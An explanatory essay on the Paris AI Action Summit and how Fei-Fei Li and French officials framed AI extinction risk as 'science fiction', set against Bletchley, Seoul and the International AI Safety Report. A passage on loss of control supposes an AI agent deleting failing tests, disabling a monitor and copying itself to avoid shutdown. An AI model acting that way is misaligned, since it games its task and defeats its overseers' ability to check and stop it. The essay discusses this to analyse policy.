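# "Science, not science fiction": how the risk of AI extinction was framed at the Paris AI Action Summit

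## What was the Paris AI Action Summit, and what came before it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted it and India co-chaired it. It was the third in a series that Britain began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where governments talked mainly about AI's most serious potential dangers. The Paris agenda was broader and more optimistic, and included investment, open tools and the harm AI was already doing. Around the time of the summit, one of the field's best-known scientists and several of the French organisers argued that AI policy should rest on science or present reality, and that scenarios of human extinction belong to science fiction. This framing dismayed researchers who think the risk of catastrophe is serious enough to need government action now, and the dispute continued long after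 the summit.

The scientist was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer science professor who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that helped set off the current AI boom. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, ran the preparations for the summit. She has a doctorate in AI. Before the summit, she had headed the trade association of the world's mobile-phone operators and co-chaired the commission that advised the French government on AI.

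### Four terms

In this debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes humans to go extinct or to permanently lose power over their future. For example, an AI system could help someone design and spread a pathogen deadly enough to kill everyone.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. For example, a program might copy itself onto computers its makers cannot reach and keep working there. The result could be a catastrophe, or expensive damage and a long clean-up, so a person can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still worry about loss of control. Some definitions are stricter than others. The UK government, in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described systems that act on their own "in a way that does not align with our intentions or values", which would include a program that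 an engineer can still switch off. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, excluded such programs by requiring that systems be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) gave the language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

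Present harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, disinformation, job loss and energy use. Another example is voice fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim trusts and asks for money.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it.

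The statement made news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The list at the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes professors from Chinese universities and a Turing laureate from France, Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble.

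The sentence gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, which made it easy to sign but also easy to dismiss. Its organisers wanted only to make it common knowledge that many experts took the worst risks seriously, and they added that the harm people already felt from AI also needed attention. One critic, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science, in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and that it drew regulators away from concrete damage.

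Within weeks, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI. He was more guarded than the statement's signatories. In an October speech, which *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* summarises, he placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told the public not to lose sleep over it yet.

The summit met at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK government deliberately limited the scope to two dangers of frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. It left out other risks because, it said, the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies were already working on them.

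Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories included the United States, China, and the future hosts in Paris, France and India. They accepted that frontier AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called bias, privacy and fairness critically important. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it imposes no binding duties. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to build their own policies on them.

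So governments had agreed that catastrophe was possible, but not that it was close. Their discussions were more reassuring. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, quotes the conclusion that current systems are "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk".

### The complaint that Bletchley was alarmist

Many people outside the meeting thought it focused on the wrong subject. Before it began, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and experts wrote to Sunak. According to the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, they objected that the agenda leaned towards speculative risks, that large technology companies dominated it, and that it left little room for the workers and communities AI already affects. In a London speech on the opening day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described an old man who loses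 his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The vocabulary of science fiction was already in use before the Paris summit. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, Kuszynski (2023) called the attention to existential risk "a waste of time" and wanted it left to philosophers. Kuszynski argued that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence, whereas unemployment and inequality were tangible problems, but also granted that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon and warned against playing down such dangers, which were half of what the Bletchley summit was about.

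These critics did not all want the same thing. The unions and rights groups were asking for a role in the discussions and for different priorities, and neither request depends on a view about whether extinction is possible. Kuszynski was making a claim about the technology. The charge of alarmism also fits the publicity around Bletchley better than the text that governments signed, which was fairly sober. But the impression of alarmism persisted, and the French organisers drew on it.

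### Seoul and the safety report

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the series. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy database AGORA, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the summit in France. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese firm Zhipu and France's Mistral AI.

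In a framework of this kind, the company first names thresholds, which are levels of risk it would regard as intolerable without safeguards. A threshold might be a model's ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company then tests how close its models are to each threshold, says which safeguards would keep the risk below it, and sets out what it will do if a model crosses it. The company promises not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is sufficient.

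The rest of the pledge is softer than that last clause. It was voluntary, and companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from their governments "as appropriate". They could also revise their approach if they publicly explained why. Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany it. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. Mistral is not on the list.

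Governments at Seoul were also more explicit about their fears than they had been at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that frontier AI might become able "to evade human oversight", through deception or by copying itself.

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present also agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited it to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations. The government commissioned Bengio to chair the report and supplied the secretariat.

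Bengio had signed the extinction statement five months earlier, but the range of contributors makes it harder to believe that the report's conclusions were fixed in advance. Ninety-six experts took part (British press releases round this up to 100). Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. France's member was Guillaume Avrin, from its national coordination office for AI. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. The experts had full discretion over the content and stated that they disagreed among themselves.

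An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in time for Seoul, and the full report appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before Paris. It covered loss of control as well as bias, fraud and job losses. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, signed a foreword with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. Chappaz described safety as "a crucial foundation for building trust" in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. The French government had therefore publicly welcomed, before its own summit, a scientific review of risks that others around the summit would call fiction.

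### Paris

France had been planning a different kind of summit for at least half a year. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote in July 2024 that France had given the risks of frontier AI lower priority in favour of openness and innovation. Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought France was acting out of national interest as well as conviction. French officials suspected that talk of grave danger served to justify rules that only the big American companies could afford, and France had its own young competitor, Mistral, to consider. Pouget also saw a difficulty in France signing the international declarations about grave threats while playing those threats down.

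The change of name from "safety" to "action" came in stages, and France was not the first host to drop "safety". At the end of Bletchley, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) still called the coming French event an AI Safety Summit. The organisers in Seoul then left "safety" out of their title and, as Pouget noted, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. By 21 May 2024, British officials were already calling the French event an "AI Action Summit". That was about eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so the new name cannot have been a concession to his government, though other things in Paris may have been.

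The main sessions took place in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall near the Champs-Élysées. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) presented the event as building on Bletchley and Seoul, with "Trust in AI" as one of five themes. More than 800 people had prepared the summit in working groups since the previous summer. A week of events surrounded it, starting with a scientific conference on 6 February. On 10 February companies, researchers, artists and campaigners met in an open forum, and on 11 February the heads of state and government held their own session.

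The Paris summit was far bigger than the one at Bletchley. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state, whereas the British had capped theirs at 100 people from 30 countries. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, chaired the leaders' session with Macron. JD Vance, the American vice-president, made his first foreign speech there, and Ursula von der Leyen spoke for the European Union. CSIS interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI and thought Macron wanted the mood to be optimistic. Bengio spent the summit going from one side event to the next, talking about the risks of the most powerful models.

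## What did Fei-Fei Li mean by "science, not science fiction"?

Li gave the summit's opening speech in the Grand Palais on 10 February 2025, but she had made her main argument shortly before, in an article for the Financial Times. In it she proposed three principles for AI policy, the first being that it should rest on "science, not science fiction". She meant partly that fears of extinction are silly, and partly that governments should measure AI before they legislate about it.

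### The article and the speech

According to TechCrunch's summary of the article, in Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'*, Li wanted policymakers to focus on what AI is now rather than on grand visions of the future, "whether utopia or apocalypse". She thought they had to understand that chatbots and "co-pilot" programs, the assistants inside office and coding software, "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness". They could then avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios" and turn to what she called vital challenges.

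Her second principle was that policy should be pragmatic rather than ideological, causing little unintended damage while still giving people a reason to innovate. Her third was that policy should strengthen the whole AI "ecosystem", including universities and open-source communities (developers who publish their software for others to use and change) as well as companies. She argued that restricting access to models and computing tools would slow progress and hurt academics most, because they have less money than companies.

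According to The Current's *Fei Fei Li "Godmother of AI" Outlines 3 Fundamental Principles*, a newsletter digest of the article, Li also suggested that bodies such as NIST could supply accurate, current information about AI's real-world effects so that lawmakers could write more precise rules. NIST is the US government's measurement and standards agency.

The speech made similar points but spent more time on method. Li complained that sensationalism filled the conversation about AI and produced misleading policies. In Kowatek's TechCrunch report of the speech, *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers*, Li calls for "a much more scientific method in assessing and measuring AI's capability and limitations". She asked governments not to hinder "upstream" research, the basic work that later leads to products, and to focus instead on practical applications, where they could guard against harm.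 She also warned that if "only a handful of companies" held the resources, the field would lose talent, open-source work and curiosity-driven research. The reporter thought she sounded both pro-business and hostile to the big AI labs. Although she objected to sensationalism, she expected historians to call this the first true era of AI and spoke of "civilizational consequences".

Later that month, Li repeated the phrase in *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), a set of interviews from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which she co-directs. She said that respecting the science starts with governments having the humility to educate themselves, and that they need to spend time and money on people who understand the technology. She called AI a double-edged sword and recommended guardrails that would still protect innovation.

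Li explained the phrase most clearly in May 2025, when Margaret Hoover, host of the American television programme *Firing Line*, asked her for an example of the wrong way to govern AI. Li answered that the wrong way starts with hyperbole, such as "this technology would end humanity" or "this technology is only utopia". She said such outcomes "hardly exist for any technology" (PBS transcript, *Fei-Fei Li*, 2025).

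So Li did mean extinction, and reading the phrase only as a plea for better data would be too generous. Her reason was technology's track record, which nuclear weapons complicate. But she objected to overselling AI as well as to warnings of extinction. In a spring 2024 interview with Issues, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, she had already complained of misinformation that creates either anxiety or "irresponsible expectations of utopia".

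### Does loss of control need a conscious machine?

Together, these statements make a three-step argument. Today's chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. Stories in which machines destroy or save humanity therefore distract from the AI that exists. So governments should measure what AI systems can do and regulate how people use them, but leave basic research alone. Li never stated the argument this explicitly, and it depends heavily on whether the second step follows from the first.

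The first difficulty is that "intentions" can mean two things. In the stronger sense, to intend something is to have it consciously in mind and want it, and chatbots may well have no such intentions. In a weaker sense, a system has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result and finds another way when one is blocked. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, and it can beat people without consciously wanting to win.

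People could lose control of an AI system that doesn't feel anything or resent anyone. The system only needs a badly specified goal and enough skill and access to pursue it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself, to make a piece of software pass all its tests. The agent could repair the software, or it could delete the tests that fail, which gives the same score for less work. If a monitoring program prevents the deletion, disabling the monitor would help the agent reach its goal. If an engineer is about to shut the agent down before it finishes, copying itself to another machine would also help.

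Researchers who worry about catastrophe describe the danger in much these terms. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that companies were shifting towards systems that can "autonomously act and pursue goals", and listed an irreversible loss of human control over such systems among the risks. They were worried about autonomy, which is a matter of what a system does. Li's own institute, Stanford HAI, takes the same approach in its short definition of AI safety, which explains loss of human control as "systems pursuing goals in unsafe ways".

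Rob Reich, a senior fellow at the institute, separated the question of AI consciousness from that of safety in the same set of interviews in which Li repeated her phrase. Reich agreed that concerns about AI consciousness and free will "remain science fiction rather than science", but called dismissing safety in order to develop AI faster "a dangerous myopia". Reich was describing the mood of the summit, not answering Li, who had just asked for guardrails. Still, the comment shows that someone can regard AI consciousness as science fiction and take safety seriously. Perhaps by accident, Reich did not mention "intentions", the only item on Li's list that bears on loss of control.

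Li's own concerns support this point. She has long worried about bias, and Hoover reminded her of a case from her book in which AI labelled Black people as gorillas. The software had no intentions, and the engineers presumably didn't intend the harm, so a system's lack of intentions doesn't show that it is safe. An agent that gets round its monitors is very different from a system that mislabels a photograph, but the difference is in how much each can do on its own.

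On that subject, the speech was more forward-looking than the article, which was about chatbots and assistants. *五億年智慧啟蒙*, a Chinese-language account of the speech by privacyux, quotes Li in English as saying that AI was "going from an observer to an actor". She meant this as good news, and her examples came from systems that understand and move through three-dimensional space, but a badly specified goal matters most in a system that acts.

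There are two more gaps between the first step and the second. The first is that Li's premise concerned the chatbots of early 2025, whereas most extinction scenarios concern later, more capable systems. She would need to add that future systems will be similar, or that governments can safely wait until they are not. A month after the summit, Li and her co-authors on a California report urged lawmakers to anticipate risks that nobody had yet conceived, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). The second gap is deliberate misuse. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, the intention is that person's, and it makes no difference whether the software has any.

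A better argument, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that the AI of early 2025 was not capable enough to escape human control, so governments with limited time should deal with other problems first. Measurement, which Li wanted, could test that claim. She came close to this argument when the American radio programme Science Friday asked whether she rejected the idea that AI poses an existential threat. She said that as a scholar she respected discussion of the subject, but that for now AI was a tool and other issues were more urgent. This judgement about priorities is easier to defend than the claim that the scenario is fiction.

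### Regulating uses instead of research

The last step, that governments should regulate applications, does not depend on consciousness, and the case for it is stronger. On Firing Line, Li said she would encourage scientific discovery and put guardrails in place as a technology gets closer to consumers and small businesses. Her first example was the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medicines, which could update its rules as AI enters its field. Her second example was cars, which she said killed people at a higher rate a century ago than they do now. Americans introduced seat belts and speed limits, she said, rather than closing down General Motors or Ford.

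This makes sense for many harms. The same language model might draft an email or advise a nurse about a dose, and a medical regulator knows far more about dosing than a general AI regulator would. The company that trained the model cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it.

But the approach assumes that harm happens when customers use a product. A company may use a new model internally before selling it, and if the model escaped control there, rules for consumer products would come too late. Upstream research is also hard to separate from the product in frontier AI, because the training run that tests a scientific idea often produces the product as well.

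Li's examples are also stricter than she made them sound. The FDA requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, which is much more than most governments require of AI developers. Seat belts became compulsory only after decades of deaths. People can learn from accidents this way as long as each accident is small, but the dispute is about whether an AI accident would stay small.

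Li and the researchers she disagreed with had similar views on measurement. In the interview with Issues, she compared AI to ibuprofen. She said that she and most people don't know exactly how the drug works, but people trust it because public and private bodies have studied it and set standards for its use. She wanted the public sector to evaluate AI in the same way, and regretted that her institute had too little money to compare language models better. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul also depend on tests of what a model can do. If such tests found a model evading its operators, then under Li's first principle, governments would have to take the finding seriously, even if it resembled science fiction.

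### Earlier versions of the argument

Li had spoken about the risks of AI before the Paris summit. A clip in the PBS programme shows her telling the US Senate in 2023 that people could misuse AI to cause harm, and that the federal government should take the lead in buying and using it ethically.

Li said that AI has no intentions at least as early as a spring 2024 interview with Issues, where she called AI a tool and said that "tools don't have independent values". She disliked talk of "AI's future", since nobody speaks of the future of electricity or steam, and preferred to speak of humanity's future. When she felt low about AI, it was because of people's irresponsibility, their distortions of what the technology is, and the unfair role of power and money. Seen this way, her denial that machines have intentions is partly a moral refusal to let developers blame the machine. That is a good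 reason to hold people responsible for AI, but it doesn't help predict how a badly specified system will behave.

In August 2024 Li attacked a particular law. SB 1047 was a Californian bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of very large AI models. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), an article for Fortune, Li made several practical objections:

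- If someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit, although no developer can predict every use.
- It would require a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down at any time. Programmers would hesitate to build on open software that someone else might switch off, and students would lose models they need to study.
- It would pick out models by computing power or by a training cost of $100 million, which she called an arbitrary threshold.
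- It would do nothing about bias or deepfakes, the fake images and recordings that people make with AI.

Li's worry about open software is the stronger objection, because it is specific and concerns people with little legal help. Her worry about universities is more speculative. She conceded that academic models were below the threshold, but argued that they would rise above it if the country put much more money into public research. She was therefore asking lawmakers to plan for something that had not happened yet, as people worried about catastrophe also do. Leaving deepfakes out of a law about the largest models is a fault only if one already thinks that deepfakes are the more serious problem.

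She added that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to work with Wiener on another bill. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 later that year.

By December 2024 Li had added the appeal to science to the other two themes. She briefed the UN Security Council on 19 December at the invitation of Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state. Her text, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024), calls for "evidence-based governance" and names algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as known risks. She said that their scale was not yet well understood, but called them "hurdles we can overcome". She did not mention loss of control or extinction, even though the council's business is peace and security.

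Most of the briefing was about who gets to build AI. Li told the council that a few countries and large corporations did much of the innovating because training takes so much data and computing power. She urged governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, and proposed an international network of research centres that would pool resources and set norms for responsible development.

Li's public support for pragmatism, universities and open software was therefore well established six months before Paris. Neither the Fortune article nor the UN briefing contains the phrase "science fiction", and Li could have made nearly all her practical recommendations in Paris without it, since none of them depends on extinction being impossible. She also told Scientific American that computing power, data and talent were rapidly concentrating in the private sector, and that this was not sustainable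 in the long term.

### Li's own company

Li was a company founder as well as a professor when she gave this advice. By October 2024 she was running World Labs, which had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). A firm that builds large AI models has an obvious interest in rules that govern how AI is used rather than how it is developed. A young firm also benefits from open access to other companies' models and from public alarm about the power of the largest companies.

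Neither of her two main policy texts of 2024 mentioned World Labs. The author note under the Fortune article describes her as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". The footnote to the UN briefing lists her posts at Stanford, a charity she co-founded and three national academies. But in the briefing itself she told the council about her recent work on "Spatial Intelligence", World Labs' field.

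Her stake later became much larger. 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the chip maker AMD announced it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares and make Li its chief scientist. The deal was expected to close at the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026). By late November, Gioino's *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (2026) already described her as AMD's new chief scientist. These later events can't show what motivated her in February 2025.

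Li's company, World Labs, seems to explain little of what she argued. To reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold, it would have had to spend more than two-fifths of everything it had raised on a single model. Li told Hoover that she had been warning for almost ten years about the drain of resources from universities, so she began long before the company existed. She also asked for public bodies to evaluate AI, which someone who only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

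People on the other side also had interests at stake, since the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement while building the systems it was about. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), an account of Li's August 2026 interview with Bloomberg, notes that the companies warn of extinction while racing to build stronger models. It also reports Li's view that Silicon Valley should examine its own part in the public's fear. Financial interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments closely. Li's argument is weak where it infers that a machine without consciousness poses no danger of extinction, and it would be just as weak if she had never founded a company. Still, it would have been better to name World Labs in both texts.

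## How did French officials describe the risk of extinction?

French officials said little about human extinction. In March 2024, the government's AI commission covered it in a few paragraphs and called it hypothetical. Bouverot often talked about leaving science fiction behind, but usually to introduce what AI could do in hospitals, schools and offices. She spoke most directly about the danger in an interview just before the summit, when she discussed AI escaping human control.

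### The AI commission's report

The French AI Commission (2024) responded to alarm about AI in a chapter of *AI: Our Ambition for France* called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, had set up the commission in September 2023. Its fifteen members, led by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, heard from about 600 people and gave Macron their conclusions six months later.

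The commission thought people need not be afraid, but should be vigilant. It wrote that existing AI would not end humanity, and that no system could yet beat people at every task, let alone threaten their existence. It said such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so they could not dominate policy. But they did justify some vigilance, so France needed to be able to test the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks.

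The commission based part of its reasoning on the history of railways. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was baseless, but railways did cause serious accidents and governments had to respond. The commission also considered what AI could do. For example, it cited a 2024 study from RAND, an American research institute, and concluded that generative AI seemed to help an attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons no more than an online search.

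The history proves little, since the commission's own example shows that some fears about a new technology come true. The point about capability is stronger, but like Li's it applied only to the systems of the day, and the commission expected later ones to be formidable. It said France should prepare for AI that is smarter than us, and predicted that machines would gradually overtake humans in more and more areas, at an uncertain pace. It warned that in the process information bubbles could weaken democracy, workers could lose their place, and a few companies could capture most of the wealth. It did not discuss in that chapter whether people could still control the machines. Perhaps it thought a gradual change would leave time to react, but it didn't make that argument.

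The commission also confused two warnings about AI. It described a declaration by 60 experts and celebrities that put extinction on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. That is the Center for AI Safety's statement, though it had several times as many signatories. But the footnote cites a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments.

Pouget wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the report "largely dismisses the risks as hype". That description fits the chapter's tone and its opening claim that "horror scenarios" would not come true with today's AI, but it omits the call for vigilance and the practical proposals that followed. The commission wanted a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and decide how to audit them, which is more than any of the summits has produced.

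### What Bouverot said before the summit

Bouverot and Aghion presented the report to a joint committee of MPs and senators on 26 March 2024. According to the minutes, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024), it was the committee's chairman, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who wished for less science fiction and more action. He was complaining both about fantasies in which AI replaces humans and about those in which it produces growth by magic.

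Bouverot spoke next and argued more cautiously than he did. She said that people had noticed some dangers of social networks too late, and that France should examine the risks of AI straight away to avoid repeating the mistake. She was referring to social and environmental risks, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to an irreversible harm such as extinction.

By July 2024 Bouverot was preparing the summit and had become warier of the subject. On a Washington AI Network podcast (2024), the host asked her why France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name. She replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. She also doubted that frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, would mean anything to citizens around the world. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with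 climate change.

She also argued that chatbots were not critical systems, because one that stops answering is annoying but doesn't delay anyone's flight. She concluded that governments should look at particular uses, such as aviation, and apply the kind of procedures those industries already had for other innovations. This is sensible for a chatbot that fails, but it doesn't cover a system that works well and pursues the wrong goal.

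In an interview published by an American news magazine in early February 2025, the reporter noted that the Paris agenda, unlike Bletchley's, did not mention the possibility of AI escaping human control. Bouverot replied, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the British had held their summit at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment". People around the world had since moved on to discussing tangible effects, she said, a change that France welcomed but had not caused.

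Judging by how the reporter arranged the article, "that risk" meant loss of control, not extinction. Bouverot may have meant that no AI had yet escaped, which few people would have disputed in February 2025. Or she may have meant that nothing suggested one ever could, a much bigger claim for which the article gives no argument. There can be evidence that an AI could escape before any AI does. The word "today" suggests that she was leaving room to change her mind.

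On 5 February, Bouverot referred to science fiction twice before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She told one MP, who had asked about investment and cybersecurity, that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see that it "is not science fiction" but a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. She thanked another, who had asked about pupils and ChatGPT, for showing how the discussion had moved from science fiction to concrete cases. The only person to mention existential risk in the two-hour hearing was Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, who said that one school of thought stressed it and another saw technology as the answer to most problems.

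At that hearing, "science fiction" mainly meant that AI feels remote and mysterious to people who have never used it. Bouverot used the phrase in the same sense in the summit's official brochure, the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, writing that the organisers wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". The sentence comes in a passage about giving everyone access to the technology and is followed by a promise of a week of demonstrations.

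Elsewhere in the same brochure, the section on trust, introduced by the summit's envoy Guillaume Poupard, calls safety and security central. It promises work on the serious risks of malicious use, one of Bletchley's two subjects, but does not cover the other, loss of control. It also promises a review of the commitments that companies had already made.

### Did she dismiss existential risk?

Bouverot used the phrase again when the summit opened on 10 February. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a Xinhua news agency report, quotes her as saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI. She then spoke about the environment and AI that serves the public interest.

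*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a critical commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a blunter account, in which the opening address told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. This is a paraphrase, and it doesn't name the speaker. Li and Bouverot both spoke at the opening, and Li objected much more explicitly to talk of the end of humanity.

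Bouverot played down the fears behind Bletchley and denied that there was evidence for one of them, but she did not say in any of these remarks that AI could not cause extinction, or even use the word. The critics' inference was still reasonable. She was talking about a summit on misuse and loss of control when she called its moment one of science fiction, so she can't have meant only that the public found AI mysterious. She made this plainer some months after the summit, when she recalled in Science|Business that people's fears about AI had once been broad and "almost science fiction-like", and had since become more focused.

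An article she wrote for the summit makes her position less clear. In *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" first among the concerns that AI raises, ahead of concentrated power, jobs and the environment. She may have meant that ordinary people would lose their say over the technology, because she then warned against a revolution led by a handful of technology giants. She did not return to the possibility that humans could lose control of AI itself. She also warned Europe against impeding AI through "excessive caution".

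### Macron and his ministers

In his editorial for the press kit, Macron acknowledged "risks and legitimate concerns" and named three: the reliability of information, the protection of rights, and access for everyone. He compared AI with the Renaissance, when, he wrote, machines were subordinate to the mind. He called the future of AI a matter of sovereignty and strategic independence. He presented the summit as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul, but did not mention extinction or systems that escape control.

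On television the evening before the summit opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion American plan for data centres, according to Piquard's Le Monde article *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*.

The agency report *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (The Express Tribune, 2025) says that Macron rejected "any subjugation" from the fast-moving technology when he addressed the summit on 11 February. He seems to have been worried about countries that depend on other countries' AI, rather than about machines subjugating people, because his own sentence went on to demand fair and open access to these innovations for the entire planet. The dangers he stressed in the speech were to privacy, cybersecurity and truthful information.

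Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible for AI, came closest among the ministers to the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit, in her foreword to the International AI Safety Report. Philippe Baptiste, the research minister, kept to the sort of demonstration Bouverot wanted. In a speech on 7 February, published by the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2025), he described how AI had helped identify pieces of Notre-Dame so that restorers could rebuild the cathedral exactly as it was.

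French diplomats referred to the worst cases in writing. A memo written after the summit by France Diplomatie, the foreign ministry's information service, says that the world must deal ambitiously both with anticipating "the most extreme risks" and with already visible abuses, such as fraud and deepfakes. The government thus left the subject to specialists' documents and kept it out of its public case for the summit.

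### The case for the French approach

Bouverot's best argument was that governments should begin with what scientists agree on. "We want to work from the level of scientific consensus," she said in the February interview, whatever that level turned out to be. A summit of around 100 countries can't settle a dispute among computer scientists, and a declaration based on one side's forecast would lose the support of many of the participants. Governments can build on their first steps as the evidence improves.

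Bouverot also had a good argument for including more countries. According to the press kit, only seven countries belonged to all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 belonged to none. She said on the podcast that countries without a testing institute could not follow what the experts were doing. People in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia kept telling her that they wanted access to computing power, data and training. A government with none of these has little reason to spend time on the safety frameworks of companies in California. It may also be more willing to cooperate on safety later if it has something to gain from AI now.

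Bouverot had a reasonable objection to voluntary pledges. She agreed with the podcast's host that "voluntary" meant nobody was checking. She wanted common standards instead of more pledges, with companies publishing how well they met them. If carried out properly, this would have been stricter than anything agreed in Seoul. By February she was saying only that there were already quite a lot of commitments and that the plan was to make them fit together better.

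The argument from consensus is the weakest of these, although it sounds the most scientific. When experts disagree about whether a disaster is possible, a government that works only from what they agree on treats the risk as zero, even though the experts have not agreed that it is zero. The report that Chappaz had just welcomed set out the experts' disagreements about losing control of AI. A government could start from that disagreement and fund research that might resolve it.

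The organisers sometimes acted before harm became tangible. In the press kit, they called AI's energy use unsustainable because of a forecast that the industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. The forecast had a real advantage over most extinction scenarios because it extended a measurable trend. It was still a forecast, though, and the French were right to act on it before power ran short.

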